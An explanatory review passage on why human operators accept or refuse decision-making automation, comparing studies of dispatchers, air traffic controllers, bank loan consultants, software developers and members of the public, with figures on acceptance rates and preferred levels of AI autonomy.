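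Deci and Ryan expect people who lack autonomy to experience need frustration, whether or not they had that freedom before. A dispatcher who has never picked a vehicle herself can suffer from it as much as one who picked them for twenty years. Either theory can explain why both dispatchers would score low on an autonomy questionnaire, so such scores can't show which theory is right.

Reactance and an unmet need for autonomy are easier to tell apart by behaviour. A dispatcher experiencing reactance might refuse vehicle 12 because the tool proposed it, even if she would have sent it herself. One whose need for autonomy is unmet might approve every proposal and gradually stop caring about the work. Reactance should also rise sharply when the tool is introduced or overrules a dispatcher, while frustration should build for as long as she has no real say.

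The smart home results look more like reactance, since people minded contradiction more than frequent help. The drone experiment looks more like need frustration. People with one live button had never had more than one, almost never refused it, and found the work less meaningful with each round. But they could also see five greyed-out buttons, which might feel like a withheld freedom.

Neither experiment was designed to compare the theories. An employer could compare them by having half of its new dispatchers choose vehicles by hand for a month before they get the tool, while the rest start with it. If reactance matters, those who once had the choice should refuse more proposals. But the month of practice would also make them better at spotting bad proposals, so the useful cases are those where the tool proposes what the dispatcher would have chosen anyway, because her skill gives her no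 reason to refuse them.

If the problem is reactance, it may help to introduce the tool to new staff first, or to stop it from reversing what people have just done. But need frustration would remain even after everyone who remembered the old system had left.

### Who has measured all three?

To test whether automation lowers acceptance by reducing people's sense of autonomy, researchers have to vary what the tool does and ask the same people how autonomous they feel and whether they would use it. Every study in this table varied automation or the user's control over it.

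| Study | Felt autonomy | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Faas and colleagues, drones | Yes | No |
| Passalacqua and colleagues, snowshoes | Yes | No |
| Ulfert and colleagues, office tools | Technostress instead | Intention to use |
| Bekier, air traffic control | No | Willingness to accept |
| Halvachi and colleagues, smart home | Two items within the acceptance scale | Yes |
| de Vreede and colleagues, chatbot | Yes | Satisfaction |
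| You and Zhou, medicines | Yes | Satisfaction and preference |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, test scores | No | Choice of the model |
| Rühr and colleagues, robo-advisor | Perceived risk instead | Intention to use |
| Frank and Otterbring, shopping | Sense of power instead | Intention to adopt |
| Schaap and colleagues, investing and dating | No | Choice of adviser |

Only the chatbot and medicine studies measured both sense of control and acceptance, and they measured acceptance as satisfaction or preference rather than a stated intention to use the tool. The chatbot only supplied information, while the medicine study automated the later steps. Both ratings fell in the medicine study, but the missing undo button could explain the drop. Patients recording their own pills also differ from operators, who answer to an employer for the result.

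For operators, then, the link between lost autonomy and refusal is inferred by combining results from different people. For example, the snowshoe students felt less autonomy, while people who read vignettes about office tools were reluctant to accept them. These results don't show that the readers were reluctant because they expected to feel like the students. The people who lose the most autonomy could even be the keenest on the tool, if it also saves them from the most tedious work.

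Studying automation, the feeling of control and acceptance together would help, but it would not settle whether the feeling explains the refusal. Researchers usually analyse such data with a mediation test, which multiplies the effect of automation on the feeling by the relationship between the feeling and acceptance among people who had the same tool. If the product differs reliably from zero, they report that the feeling mediates the effect. Assigning tools at random makes the first estimate trustworthy but not the second, because the feeling itself was not assigned at random.

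Suppose, for example, that an automatic tool lowers people's sense of autonomy by one point and, for an unrelated reason such as financial risk, also lowers their willingness to use it by one point. Suppose also that some people are wary of technology in general, which lowers both ratings equally, and that this wariness varies as much between people as the random noise in the autonomy ratings. Among people with the same tool, each extra point of autonomy is then associated with half a point more willingness. The mediation test multiplies −1 by 0.5 and attributes half of the lost willingness to lost autonomy. The true share is zero, because autonomy has no effect on willingness in this example. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

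The decision to refuse may also cause the reported loss of control. Someone who has already decided against a shopping assistant may say it makes her feel powerless because that justifies her decision. Asking about power before asking whether she would use the assistant doesn't rule this out, because she may have already decided while reading the description.

A better test would change operators' sense of autonomy without changing the tool. The adjustable forecasts come close, because everyone gets the same model, but people who can adjust the forecasts can also try to correct the model's errors. A choice with no effect on the result, like the choice of key in the balloon experiment, would avoid that problem. Experimenters could give half of a group of dispatchers a choice like this, make sure they understand it changes nothing, and ask everyone how autonomous they feel and whether they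 want to keep the tool. If those with the choice felt more autonomous and were more willing to keep the tool, neither better performance nor lower risk could be the reason.

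## Could the refusal have causes other than lost control?

A dispatcher who rejects the vehicle the tool chose may think that another one would be better. She may also dislike the tool because it takes over the part of the job she enjoys most, or because her employer will blame her for choices she barely influences. None of these reasons requires her to care about autonomy. If they explain most refusals, operators could accept a tool that chooses for them, as long as they agreed with its choices, kept the interesting work and had fair rules about blame.

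### Controllers who turned down their own solutions

Air traffic controllers have repeatedly rejected software that finds conflicts between aircraft and proposes how to resolve them. They may reject it because it solves conflicts in ways they never would. A program might look for the shortest route, while a controller puts the aircraft on diverging courses because that guarantees they stay apart. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) uses its title phrase to mean how closely a machine's behaviour and apparent reasoning match those of the person using it. If a mismatch causes the refusals, controllers should have little objection to a machine that solves each conflict exactly as they would.

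Nobody could build such a machine, so a European research project called MUFASA faked one. Sixteen controllers from Shannon, Ireland, first resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute simulations. In the fourth week of the study, they worked with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict, and half replayed a colleague's different but safe solution. The researchers had rotated the scenarios and renamed the waypoints, and controllers said afterwards that they hadn't recognised their own solutions.

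Controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues' (F(1,15) = 10.6, p = .005). The adviser had the same authority in both cases, so loss of control can't explain the gap of 18 percentage points. Controllers refused 43.4% of their colleagues' solutions, and mismatch with their own solutions seems to account for about two fifths of those refusals.

Controllers rejected about a quarter of their own solutions when they thought a machine had produced them. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a page about the follow-up project, reports 61 rejections out of 256 (23.8%), while Westin's thesis reports 64 (25%).

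The instructions may have encouraged some of the refusals. The researchers told controllers that the advice would always resolve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and urged them to look for solutions they preferred. A controller who followed those instructions conscientiously could refuse good advice. A controller who refuses one proposal may also still want the tool.

Controllers took 6.9 seconds on average to refuse advice and 4.7 to accept it, so they seem to have considered it before refusing, rather than reacting by reflex against being told what to do. They may, however, have spent the extra time working out an alternative. Accepting advice doesn't always mean agreeing with it. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advice in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic, a gap about as large as the one between their own solutions and their colleagues'. Westin suspects that they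 didn't fully evaluate the advice when they were busy.

MUFASA could have tested lost control directly, because it also varied whether the adviser needed the controller's consent or only gave her a veto. This made no difference, but the two versions differed only when the controller failed to press "accept" or "reject" within 15 seconds. Controllers usually responded within five or six seconds, so the null result provides very little evidence about the effect of authority.

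### Would they solve it the same way again?

Controllers may have refused their own solutions because they no longer agreed with them. To check how stable their preferences were, Westin analysed the solutions the same sixteen controllers had produced by hand. Each had faced four conflicts four times, and he counted a controller as consistent on a conflict if at least three of the four solutions matched.

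How consistent the controllers were depends on what counts as a match. If the same aircraft only has to pass ahead of the other, 94% of controllers were consistent on the first conflict, 44% on the second, 81% on the third and 100% on the fourth. Far fewer were consistent when the match also had to include which aircraft the controller moved, whether she changed its heading or speed, and in which direction. On the second conflict, only one of the sixteen was consistent in all these details.

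MUFASA's test of whether advice matched a controller's own solution used these same details. Controllers therefore probably would not have chosen some of the replayed solutions again, even if they still wanted the same aircraft to go first.

Controllers' inconsistency could easily explain the refusals, but it would predict many more than occurred. If controllers had refused every solution that differed in detail from what they would have done that day, they would have refused much more than a quarter of their own solutions and nearly all of their colleagues', so they evidently tolerated many differences. A more direct test would check whether controllers who solved a conflict the same way every time were less likely to refuse a replay of it. The experiment recorded both consistency and refusals for the same controllers.

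The follow-up project tested fourteen Swedish controllers and trainees on a single conflict between aircraft crossing at right angles. Westin, Borst and Hilburn report in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* that ten of them solved it the same way all four times. The count is generous because it includes anyone who was consistent by at least one of four definitions.

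Participants' actions also differed from their stated preferences. Seven participants consistently had aircraft A pass behind aircraft B. When the researchers later asked how they would like to solve the conflict, nobody gave that answer, and four people said they would send B behind A. A tool that followed their stated preferences would have contradicted their habits, so it isn't obvious which of the two a "conformal" machine should copy. Westin and colleagues conclude that this kind of variability could have caused the MUFASA refusals, which is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

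### Advice from a working system

A later project, MAHALO, replaced the replays with advice from working software. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues analysed data from 32 controllers in Italy and Sweden. Some advice followed the controller's own earlier solutions and some followed those of the group. The rest came from a program designed to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible, regardless of the controllers' preferences.

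In one Swedish scenario, controllers agreed much more with the personal and group advice than with the optimised advice (both p < .001). In one Italian scenario, however, they agreed more with the optimised advice than with the personal advice (p = .028). This is still consistent with strategic conformance, because they also rated the optimised advice as closer to what they would have done themselves. The personal advice probably did not reflect each controller's own style well, since it was based on only six solutions per conflict from each controller, and most controllers varied their solutions.

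Controllers could also adjust the advice before accepting it, which helps to separate disagreement from a wish for control. If they adjust advice mainly because they want control, they should do so even when they agree with it. The researchers compared controllers who usually left about as much distance between aircraft as the optimised advice did with those who usually left more or less. In one Italian scenario, with the most detailed display, the median change in distance was zero in the first group and 2.57 nautical miles in the second (p < .001), so at least half of the first group kept the advised distance.

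In the corresponding Swedish comparison, even the group with the closer preferences changed the distance by a median of 1.05 nautical miles, against 3.24 in the other group. Some controllers in that group may have wanted to make the solution their own, but their usual distances differed from the advice by up to 2.7 nautical miles, so they could just have been correcting it. With nine controllers per group in Italy and seven in Sweden, these comparisons are suggestive at best.

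More detailed explanations didn't make controllers more accepting of the advice. If anything, they were slightly less accepting. Westin and colleagues suggest that the extra detail made it easier for controllers to see that the advice differed from what they wanted. An employer who explains a tool's choices to win operators over may therefore give some of them better reasons to refuse.

Disagreement and lost autonomy overlap as explanations for refusal. Endorsement is central to autonomy as Deci and Ryan define it, and people more easily endorse a solution they would have chosen themselves, so disagreeing with the machine's solution could cause refusals by lowering autonomy. Disagreement is most clearly an alternative to the narrower explanation that people mind losing the choice even when the machine chooses what they wanted.

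### Do they distrust machines?

A controller might also refuse advice because it comes from a machine. In his review of earlier research, Westin notes that people tend to judge machines strictly by their performance and forgive a machine's errors less readily than a person's, perhaps because they can't see how the machine went wrong. Such a controller would accept a solution from a colleague but refuse the same one from software, no matter who made the final decision.

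The follow-up project tested this with five experienced controllers. The researchers labelled the advice as coming from another controller in one session and from automation in the other. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, which left almost no room for a difference between the two labels. Two admitted to accepting advice they disagreed with. In a questionnaire, the group slightly preferred the human adviser and considered that adviser's solutions safer and more like their own, although the solutions were identical. The label may therefore have affected their opinions, but a sample of five is too small to show whether it affects refusals.

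The project also raised the possibility that controllers resist advice from anyone, including colleagues. Such resistance would look much more like a wish to solve the problem themselves than distrust of machines.

Other evidence from controllers suggests that distrust is only a modest factor in refusal. In Bekier's survey, trust barely helped to predict acceptance. Bekier and colleagues also asked the 20 controllers they interviewed what they disliked about their existing tools. Of the 31 complaints, 14 were about user-friendliness, 11 about functionality and only 6 about quality, which included inaccuracy and false alarms. Poor design seems to annoy controllers more often than unreliability does. But air traffic control automation at the time mostly gathered and displayed data, and controllers might worry more about errors in a tool that chose headings for them.

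Researchers can also mistake distrust for a wish for control, because a dispatcher who expects the tool to make errors may say on a questionnaire that she wants to make her own decisions.

### Losing the best part of the job

Perhaps controllers would accept losing most decisions, but not the ones that make the job worth doing. The same interviews give some support for this. When Bekier and colleagues asked which parts of the work were most motivating, 15 of the 39 answers were about radar work, including six about detecting and resolving conflicts. Another nine mentioned the challenge. The most common complaint, in 9 of 24 answers, was having no traffic. A tool that resolved conflicts by itself would leave controllers with more of the idle watching they already dislike.

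Bekier and colleagues conclude that controllers would welcome automation of boring and standardised tasks, such as managing flight data or handing aircraft over to the next sector. This conclusion fits the complaints about monotony, but it is partly an inference, because none of the six interview questions was directly about which tasks controllers would like to give up.

All 20 controllers also denied that automation could perform the core tasks better than a person, though the researchers acknowledge that the question was leading. Even taken at face value, the answer could mean that controllers were defending work they love, or that they thought, perhaps correctly in 2011, that the machines weren't good enough. The second explanation doesn't involve attachment to the work.

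Attachment and lost choice lead to different predictions about which stages of automation controllers will reject. Finding a conflict is mostly analysing information, while resolving it means selecting an action. A controller who enjoys both tasks should object when software takes over either one, but a controller who minds only the loss of choice should be happy for software to find the conflicts. Bekier's tipping point supports the lost-choice explanation, since it came where the tool took over the decision, even among people who weren't controllers.

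Attachment could still strengthen the objection, and a tool can intrude on the core of the job without making any decisions. In MUFASA, the basic display marked safe and unsafe headings and left the controller to choose a heading. Several participants said that they tended to feel "driven" by the interface, and that they reacted to it and assessed conflicts less thoroughly when they were busy.

Within a core task, operators' attachment to the work is hard to separate from their wish for autonomy, because the freedom to decide may be what makes the task enjoyable. A comparison therefore has to include decisions that operators find dull. If a dispatcher resents software that picks ambulances but is delighted when it schedules lunch breaks, her reaction would suggest that the kind of choice matters more to her than having one, since she lost a choice in both cases.

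### Answering for someone else's choice

An operator who doesn't care about autonomy or the work can still have a good reason to refuse a tool if it makes the decisions and she takes the blame. The fear of blame has some basis, since *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that people tended to blame the human rather than the AI, even when both had made the same decision.

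To show that responsibility exceeds influence, researchers need to measure influence. *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making* (Saad and Meyer, 2025) adapts an existing model of how much a person contributes to a joint outcome. This appears to be the ResQu model, which Meyer developed with Nir Douer. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) defines a person's causal responsibility as her unique share in determining what the whole system does.

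For a simple case in which the machine gives one of two signals and the person takes one of two actions, *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) reduces this to a ratio:

Responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

X is the person's action and Y is the machine's signal. H(X) is the entropy of X, which measures how uncertain we are about what she will do. It is the sum of each action's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the machine's signal. Her responsibility is 0 if knowing the signal removes all our uncertainty about her action, and 1 if it removes none.

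Suppose a dispatcher has two ambulances, and the tool proposes each of them half the time. H(X) is then 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. Her responsibility depends on how often she follows the tool:

| Proposals she follows | Causal responsibility |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

An operator who overrules one proposal in ten has a larger share in the decisions than one might guess, because we can't tell in advance which proposals she will overrule.

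The measure describes how much influence a dispatcher has, regardless of how well she uses it. A dispatcher who overrules one proposal in ten at random scores as high as one who catches the tool's mistakes. Another might check every proposal carefully, find nothing wrong and score 0, although she would have stepped in if the tool had failed. A low score therefore doesn't prove that someone neglected her duty, or that it would be unfair to hold her responsible. As *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* points out, people who assign responsibility may also consider someone's authority, duties and opportunities to prevent the error.

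Saad and Meyer had 400 people decide whether a signal was present, with help from automation. People contributed less to the outcome when they supervised the automation's decisions than when it advised them. This broadly matched the model. So promoting a dispatcher from "decision-maker with an adviser" to "supervisor of an automatic system" may reduce her influence just by describing her role differently. If she is still responsible for every ambulance, the gap between her responsibility and her influence grows.

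This finding shows that the gap can widen, but not that operators refuse tools because of it. They would first have to notice it. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, distinguish the contribution the model predicts from the one people make and the one they think they make, and warn that people's perceptions may be wrong. A dispatcher may overestimate her influence and feel no unfairness, or underestimate it and refuse a tool that leaves her plenty of say.

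### The loan consultants who changed the data

Loan consultants at a German bank tried to regain their influence over lending decisions after an AI system took them over. Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, interviewed 39 of the consultants, 14 managers and 11 people from the company that supplied the system. The consultants had previously used a tool from the same company that only made recommendations. Since 2017, the AI system had decided on private loans of up to about $100,000 and set the terms. Consultants entered the customer's details and announced the result. They could not overrule it and did not know how the system had reached it.

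Some experienced consultants worked out which details affected the system's decision and changed them. One explained that the system turned down people who had only recently moved to Germany but didn't necessarily check the date, so entering two years instead of one could turn a rejection into an approval. Another said consultants might do this for a customer who seemed nice, and perhaps subconsciously "to get back a certain capability". The supplier could detect such changes and tolerated some, but stepped in when it found a cluster at one branch.

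Faas and colleagues cite this as an example of people regaining their autonomy. That's a reasonable reading, but the consultants' behaviour fits other explanations. Someone who changes an entry to help a customer may think the system's answer is wrong. Most of the experienced consultants also felt the system had reduced them to data entry assistants, which suggests that they missed the core of their profession. Strich and colleagues interpret the manipulation as a way to protect a professional identity.

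The case is weaker evidence for unmatched responsibility, though it might seem to fit that explanation best. The experienced consultants whom Strich and colleagues quote complain about losing power and respect, not about taking the blame for bad loans. They had to deliver decisions they couldn't explain, which is unpleasant but different from being liable for them.

Less experienced consultants had just as little say, but they liked the system. Many had come from the service desk, and the system let them do a job they would not previously have been qualified for. They were happy to pass responsibility for rejections to the system because that spared them arguments with customers. One said that since the system decides, "you can't actually make mistakes".

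This contrast is hard to explain if having no control is enough to make people reject a tool. It fits reactance better, since the newcomers had never had the freedom that the experienced consultants lost. It also suggests that people may accept having little influence when they can hand over responsibility too. But the groups differed in much more than their history with loan decisions. The newcomers had gained a better job, while the experienced consultants had watched theirs become easier for others to do. The case also shows that some people will manipulate data, but not how common this is, because Strich and colleagues don't count how many consultants did it.

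### Changes that would separate the explanations

An experiment that gives operators more say can't distinguish these explanations. A button that lets a dispatcher overrule the tool would give her a choice, but also a way to correct bad answers, protection against errors, part of her old job and more influence over the outcomes she is responsible for. More useful experiments would change one of these other factors without changing her authority, or remove an equally free choice from a different part of her job.

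| Possible reason for refusing | Change that should reduce refusals | Why lost choice predicts little change |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | The tool sends the ambulance she would have sent | She still didn't choose it |
| Distrust | She sees a long record of the tool's good decisions | The record gives her no more choice |
| Attachment to core work | The tool schedules breaks instead of choosing ambulances | She loses a choice either way |
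| Unmatched responsibility | Her employer takes the blame for the tool's decisions | She has no more say than before |

The test for disagreement is the hardest to interpret, because an operator who endorses the tool's choice may feel autonomous even though she didn't make it. It would help to ask her both whether she had a choice and whether she endorses the tool's choice. The test for attachment needs to compare two decisions that she makes about equally often and with about equal freedom. Otherwise, she may prefer one version simply because it takes less control away from her.

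Changing who takes the blame is probably the easiest to try, since it requires no new software. An employer could tell half of its dispatchers, in writing, that they won't be held responsible for an ambulance the tool chose, then compare how willing the two halves are to keep using the tool. If the promise made no difference even to those who believed it, fear of blame would be a poor explanation for the refusal. If it removed most of the reluctance, the employer would have little reason to redesign the tool to give dispatchers more autonomy.

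## When are people willing to let a machine decide?

Software developers are a good group for testing whether blame and attachment make people hold on to decisions, because AI tools can now do much of their work but developers still have to answer for the result. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 448 Microsoft developers about where they did and did not want AI. The researchers sorted 1,535 answers on a five-level scale by the most autonomy a developer would accept from AI on a given task.

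| Level | What the AI does | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Everything |
| 2 | Makes suggestions | Decides and produces the work |
| 3 | Produces the work | Approves it before it takes effect |
| 4 | Decides and acts | Can veto |
| 5 | Decides and acts | Little or nothing |

Choudhuri and colleagues focus on two steps on this scale. At the "action boundary", between levels 2 and 3, developers let AI produce the code or document instead of only giving advice on it. At the "decision-making boundary", between levels 3 and 4, the developers' approval becomes optional.

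"Action" here means preparing the action for approval, not action implementation. At level 3 the AI writes the code, but the code isn't used until the developer approves it, much as at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. For a dispatcher, the equivalent system would choose the vehicle, load the route and write the message to the crew, and the dispatcher would only have to press a button.

Developers chose level 3 or below in 74% of answers, let AI decide subject to their veto in 10%, and accepted full automation in 16%. The median answer for coding, testing and infrastructure was level 3. Bekier's survey of controllers left open whether people think a tool has taken the decision when it chooses or only when it stops waiting for consent. For much of their technical work, these developers seem to have accepted a tool that chooses, as long as it waits for their consent. They were stricter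 about design, planning and work with people, such as mentoring, where the median answer was level 2.

### Blame, craft and workload

The developers also rated each task on how responsible they felt for its outcome (accountability), how much they identified with it and enjoyed it for its own sake (identity), how much mental effort it took (demands) and how important it was (value). The table shows how the odds of crossing each boundary changed when a rating was one standard deviation higher, with 95% confidence intervals.

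| Rating | Letting AI act | Letting AI decide |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 0.82 (0.70–0.98) | 0.91 (0.76–1.09) |
| Identity | 0.89 (0.74–1.07) | 0.78 (0.64–0.95) |
| Demands | 0.97 (0.83–1.14) | 1.20 (1.05–1.42) |
| Value | 0.95 (0.79–1.13) | 1.05 (0.87–1.27) |

These effects are modest. A developer with a 50% chance of letting AI produce a piece of work would have about a 45% chance if she felt one standard deviation more accountable for it. If she had a 26% chance of letting AI decide, that chance would fall to about 22% for a task closer to her professional identity and rise to about 30% for a more demanding one.

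The results fit two of the rival explanations for refusal, unmatched responsibility and attachment to core work. One developer said of reviewing code that "marking my approval puts my name on it". But the results don't rule out lost autonomy. The survey had no question about developers' sense of autonomy, and enjoying a task for its own sake is close to what Deci and Ryan call intrinsic motivation, which they expect to suffer when people lose autonomy.

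Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that accountability determines whether developers let AI act, while identity and demands determine whether they let it decide. The evidence for this division is weak. Accountability and identity each lowered the odds that developers would let AI act and the odds that they would let it decide, but each effect was significant for only one of the two. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, only the effect of demands comes close to differing reliably between acting and deciding. None of the three significant results would remain so after a strict correction for the eight tests in the table. It seems safer to conclude only that developers are somewhat more protective of work they feel responsible for or identify with.

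### From a sentence to a level

The researchers inferred the levels from developers' answers to open questions instead of asking them to pick one. For each kind of work, developers described where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle. The researchers then wrote rules for converting the answers into levels. The rules check for certain phrases, starting with refusals and moving up towards full automation, and stop at the first match. Three language models applied the rules separately, and the majority result was used. Two researchers recoded the answers of 67 developers and agreed closely with the models (κ = 0.95 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement).

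That agreement shows that people and models apply the rules in the same way, but the rules may not reflect what a developer would allow, mainly because people leave things out of their answers. An answer that says AI should do a task, but mentions neither approval nor a veto, falls between levels 3 and 4 under the rules. The published shares count it as level 3, as if the developer had asked to approve the work. Only about 8% of all answers fell between two levels, so this can't have inflated the 74% by much.

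At the other end, an answer about automated tests with the phrase "AI handles it" counted as level 5, although the respondent may have expected to be able to stop the AI. This could be why more answers were rated level 5 than level 4, since few people mention a veto they take for granted.

The choice of respondents may matter more. Of the 860 people who passed the other checks, Choudhuri and colleagues dropped 412 for writing nothing substantive. A developer with no objection to AI has little to write about what it shouldn't handle, so the survey may exaggerate how many want to keep the final say. Microsoft's enthusiasm for AI probably has the opposite effect, as does excluding developers who had never used it.

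### Do people want the final say?

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about AI agents in daily life. Each person judged nine of 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas such as travel, personal finance and mental health. Participants imagined that an AI could do the whole task and rated how much of it they would want the AI to do. They chose "the entire amount" in 15% of cases, "a lot" in 26%, "a moderate amount" in 26%, "a little" in 18% and "none" in 16%. They most wanted to automate travel and communication, and least wanted to automate mental health and emotional support, where 32% of answers were "none".

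Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the task while a human keeps the final authority. One participant, for example, wanted an AI to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

Of 2,156 usable descriptions of how the AI should do the task, 48% called for the AI to carry it out or produce the result, and 66% called for help or collaboration. Only 8.8% clearly kept review, approval or the final decision for the person. People who wanted no AI at all never saw the question. Most participants therefore didn't ask for humans to have final authority, which is the researchers' interpretation of the answers.

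The low figure doesn't show that the other 91% would give up the final say, either. The question was about how the AI should perform the task, and someone who writes "book me the cheapest flight" may assume that it will check before paying. Developers who were asked what AI should *not* handle mentioned limits far more often. Much of this difference may come from how the two surveys worded their questions. Asking people directly whether an AI may book a flight without checking with them would be more informative than either question.

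The rating scales give Wheeler and colleagues' conclusion firmer support. On average, participants trusted a team of a human and an AI more than an AI alone (3.43 against 3.02 out of 5), and they only moderately wanted the AI to lead such a team (2.65). How much collaboration they thought a task needed did not predict how much of the task they wanted the AI to do (p = .554). People can apparently want AI to do most of the work and still want to be involved. Workers may feel similarly. In an audit of 844 occupational tasks cited by Wheeler and colleagues, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI.

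Trust in the AI was the best predictor of how much automation people wanted. Each extra point of trust was associated with a preference for almost half a point more automation on a five-point scale. People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted slightly less of it. Whether a task's results mattered for their well-being or identity made no difference, whereas the developers' ratings of identity did. The two questions differ, though, because someone can love doing a task whose results barely affect her life.

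### The situation or the person?

An employer configuring a tool needs to know whether each operator's preferences change over time or whether operators simply differ from one another. In one vignette experiment, 116 people imagined working in an emergency control centre, a setting they knew from earlier experiments. The twelve vignettes varied six features of the situation, such as low or high workload. People preferred different levels of automation in different situations, but these differences disappeared once the researchers controlled for each person's general preference.

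This apparent evidence that the person matters rather than the situation is odd. A person's general preference is the same whether she is judging a quiet shift or a busy one, so it can't explain why her answers differ. Controlling for it should leave the difference intact.

A common statistical problem can make such a difference disappear. Suppose people whose general preference is level 4 want one more level of automation on a busy shift, while people whose preference is level 2 want half a level more. Nearly everyone then wants more automation when it is busy. But if researchers add the general preference to a standard analysis without centring it on its average, they test the effect of a busy shift on someone whose preference is zero, for whom this pattern predicts no change. Whether or not this happened here, the disappearance of the differences is a poor reason to conclude that situations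 don't matter.

People differ a great deal in how much they will let a machine decide. In the developer survey, the predictors, including the type of task, explained about 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy. Giving each developer a separate baseline raised this to 49%. Some of the increase may reflect writing habits, because a person who always writes in blunt commands could come out at the same level for every task. The type of task also mattered more than the 7% suggests. Choudhuri and colleagues estimate that a developer with a 30% chance of letting AI decide about coding would have only about a 12% chance of letting it decide about mentoring, communication and similar work.

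How much the situation matters also depends on how much it changes. In *Delegation of moral tasks to automated agents*, Liehner, Brauner and colleagues (2021) had 43 people play a game in which they repeatedly chose between an automated delivery vehicle and manual control. The researchers varied what an accident could damage, how reliable the vehicle had been and where the delivery took place.

| Situation | Choices of the automated vehicle |
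|---|---|
| Only other people's property at risk | 73% |
| People at risk | 36% |
| Vehicle reliable 60% of the time | 27% |
| Vehicle reliable 80% of the time | 45% |
| Vehicle reliable 100% of the time | 89% |
| Warehouse | 56% |
| Hospital | 52% |

Participants' overall rates of choosing the vehicle had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. The danger to people and the vehicle's record therefore changed their choices by much more than individuals typically differed from the average. With less drastic changes, such as moving the delivery from a warehouse to a hospital, differences between participants would have mattered more.

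Participants seem to have feared mistakes more than they minded the machine being in charge. When the vehicle had a perfect record, they chose it 83% of the time, even when people were at risk. An operator who insists on control in dangerous situations may give it up once the tool has proved reliable.

Difficulty can make people either more or less willing to hand over a decision. Developers were more willing to let AI decide on demanding tasks. But *Between compliance and complexity*, a study of ambulance dispatchers with a system that assigns vehicles automatically, reports that they used it less when the emergency was more complex. The two studies may concern different kinds of difficulty. One developer who accepted full automation wrote that there was "simply too much work to do", whereas a complex emergency is a single hard case, about which the dispatcher may have information that the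 system lacks.

This explanation also fits the controllers in MUFASA, who accepted more advice in heavy traffic. A dispatcher might gladly leave ten routine calls to the software so she can handle a motorway pile-up herself.

### Glad to hand over the schedule

People sometimes prefer to give up a decision entirely. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, expected workers to be happiest with partial control. They had 24 people each assemble a Lego model with a robot and a human assistant. Each team had to fetch and build eight kits, and the researchers varied who assigned this work. In one round the participant assigned all of it, in another the participant picked their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest, and in a third the robot assigned everything. The robot set the order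 of the tasks in every round.

Participants liked it best when the robot assigned all the tasks. They were more willing to work with it again this way than if they shared the decision or made it themselves (both p < .001). This is a serious counterexample to the claim that automating decisions lowers acceptance, because the robot assigned people's tasks as well as its own.

The robot was also much better at scheduling. Assigning and ordering the work took an average of 315 seconds when participants made all the assignments, 108 when they chose only their own tasks and 30 when they left it to the robot. The assembly itself took 582, 564 and 520 seconds, respectively. Participants never saw these figures, but they had to plan the work of three team members on paper, which one of them called "a headache". They were recruited from around a university campus, not from a factory, and had no professional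 pride invested in scheduling the assembly of Lego kits. The developer survey suggests that people would give up a decision that is demanding and has little to do with their identity.

Some participants disagreed. One said there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". Others wanted the robot to assign tasks but let people override it if they became bored or overwhelmed.

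Gombolay and colleagues repeated the experiment with a human co-leader to test whether participants simply wanted to be rid of a chore, in which case they would be expected to be equally pleased to hand it to a person. The human co-leader pretended to write the schedule while the robot's algorithm produced it. In this version, who assigned the work made a significant difference to only two questions, both about the team's performance. Participants thought more highly of the human co-leader than of the robot overall, but having authority improved their opinion of the robot more.

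Gombolay and colleagues had predicted this because people expect less of robots and so are more impressed by one that can organise a team. Participants in the human team may also have had less time to gain by handing over the schedule, since they spent only 220 seconds on it when they made all the assignments.

In *Is it me or is it us*, people saw a partly autonomous agent more as a team member and less as a tool than an agent with no autonomy, and high autonomy did not reliably change that. So a machine that does more on its own doesn't necessarily alienate the people who work with it. But people may see a machine as part of the team and still not want it to decide, just as a dispatcher might not let a new colleague choose the ambulances on a busy night.

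### Does reluctance wear off?

People may refuse automation because they haven't used it enough. Among the developers, those with more AI experience had higher odds of letting it decide (odds ratio 1.29), although years of writing software made no significant difference. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted more of that task automated, and job experience weakened the reluctance in Ulfert and colleagues' vignette studies. But people who like AI also use it more, so enthusiasm could explain both the experience and the willingness.

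An experiment avoids this problem by giving everyone the same experience. In the air traffic control simulation, the 40 participants trained on the program, then completed one exercise with automation and one without, in varying order. They accepted less automation after trying it, which is direct evidence against the idea that exposure makes people less reluctant, at least in the short run. One exercise may be long enough to notice that a tool is clumsy or that watching it is dull, but too short to learn when to trust it.

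Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which asks permission for each action unless the user changes the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

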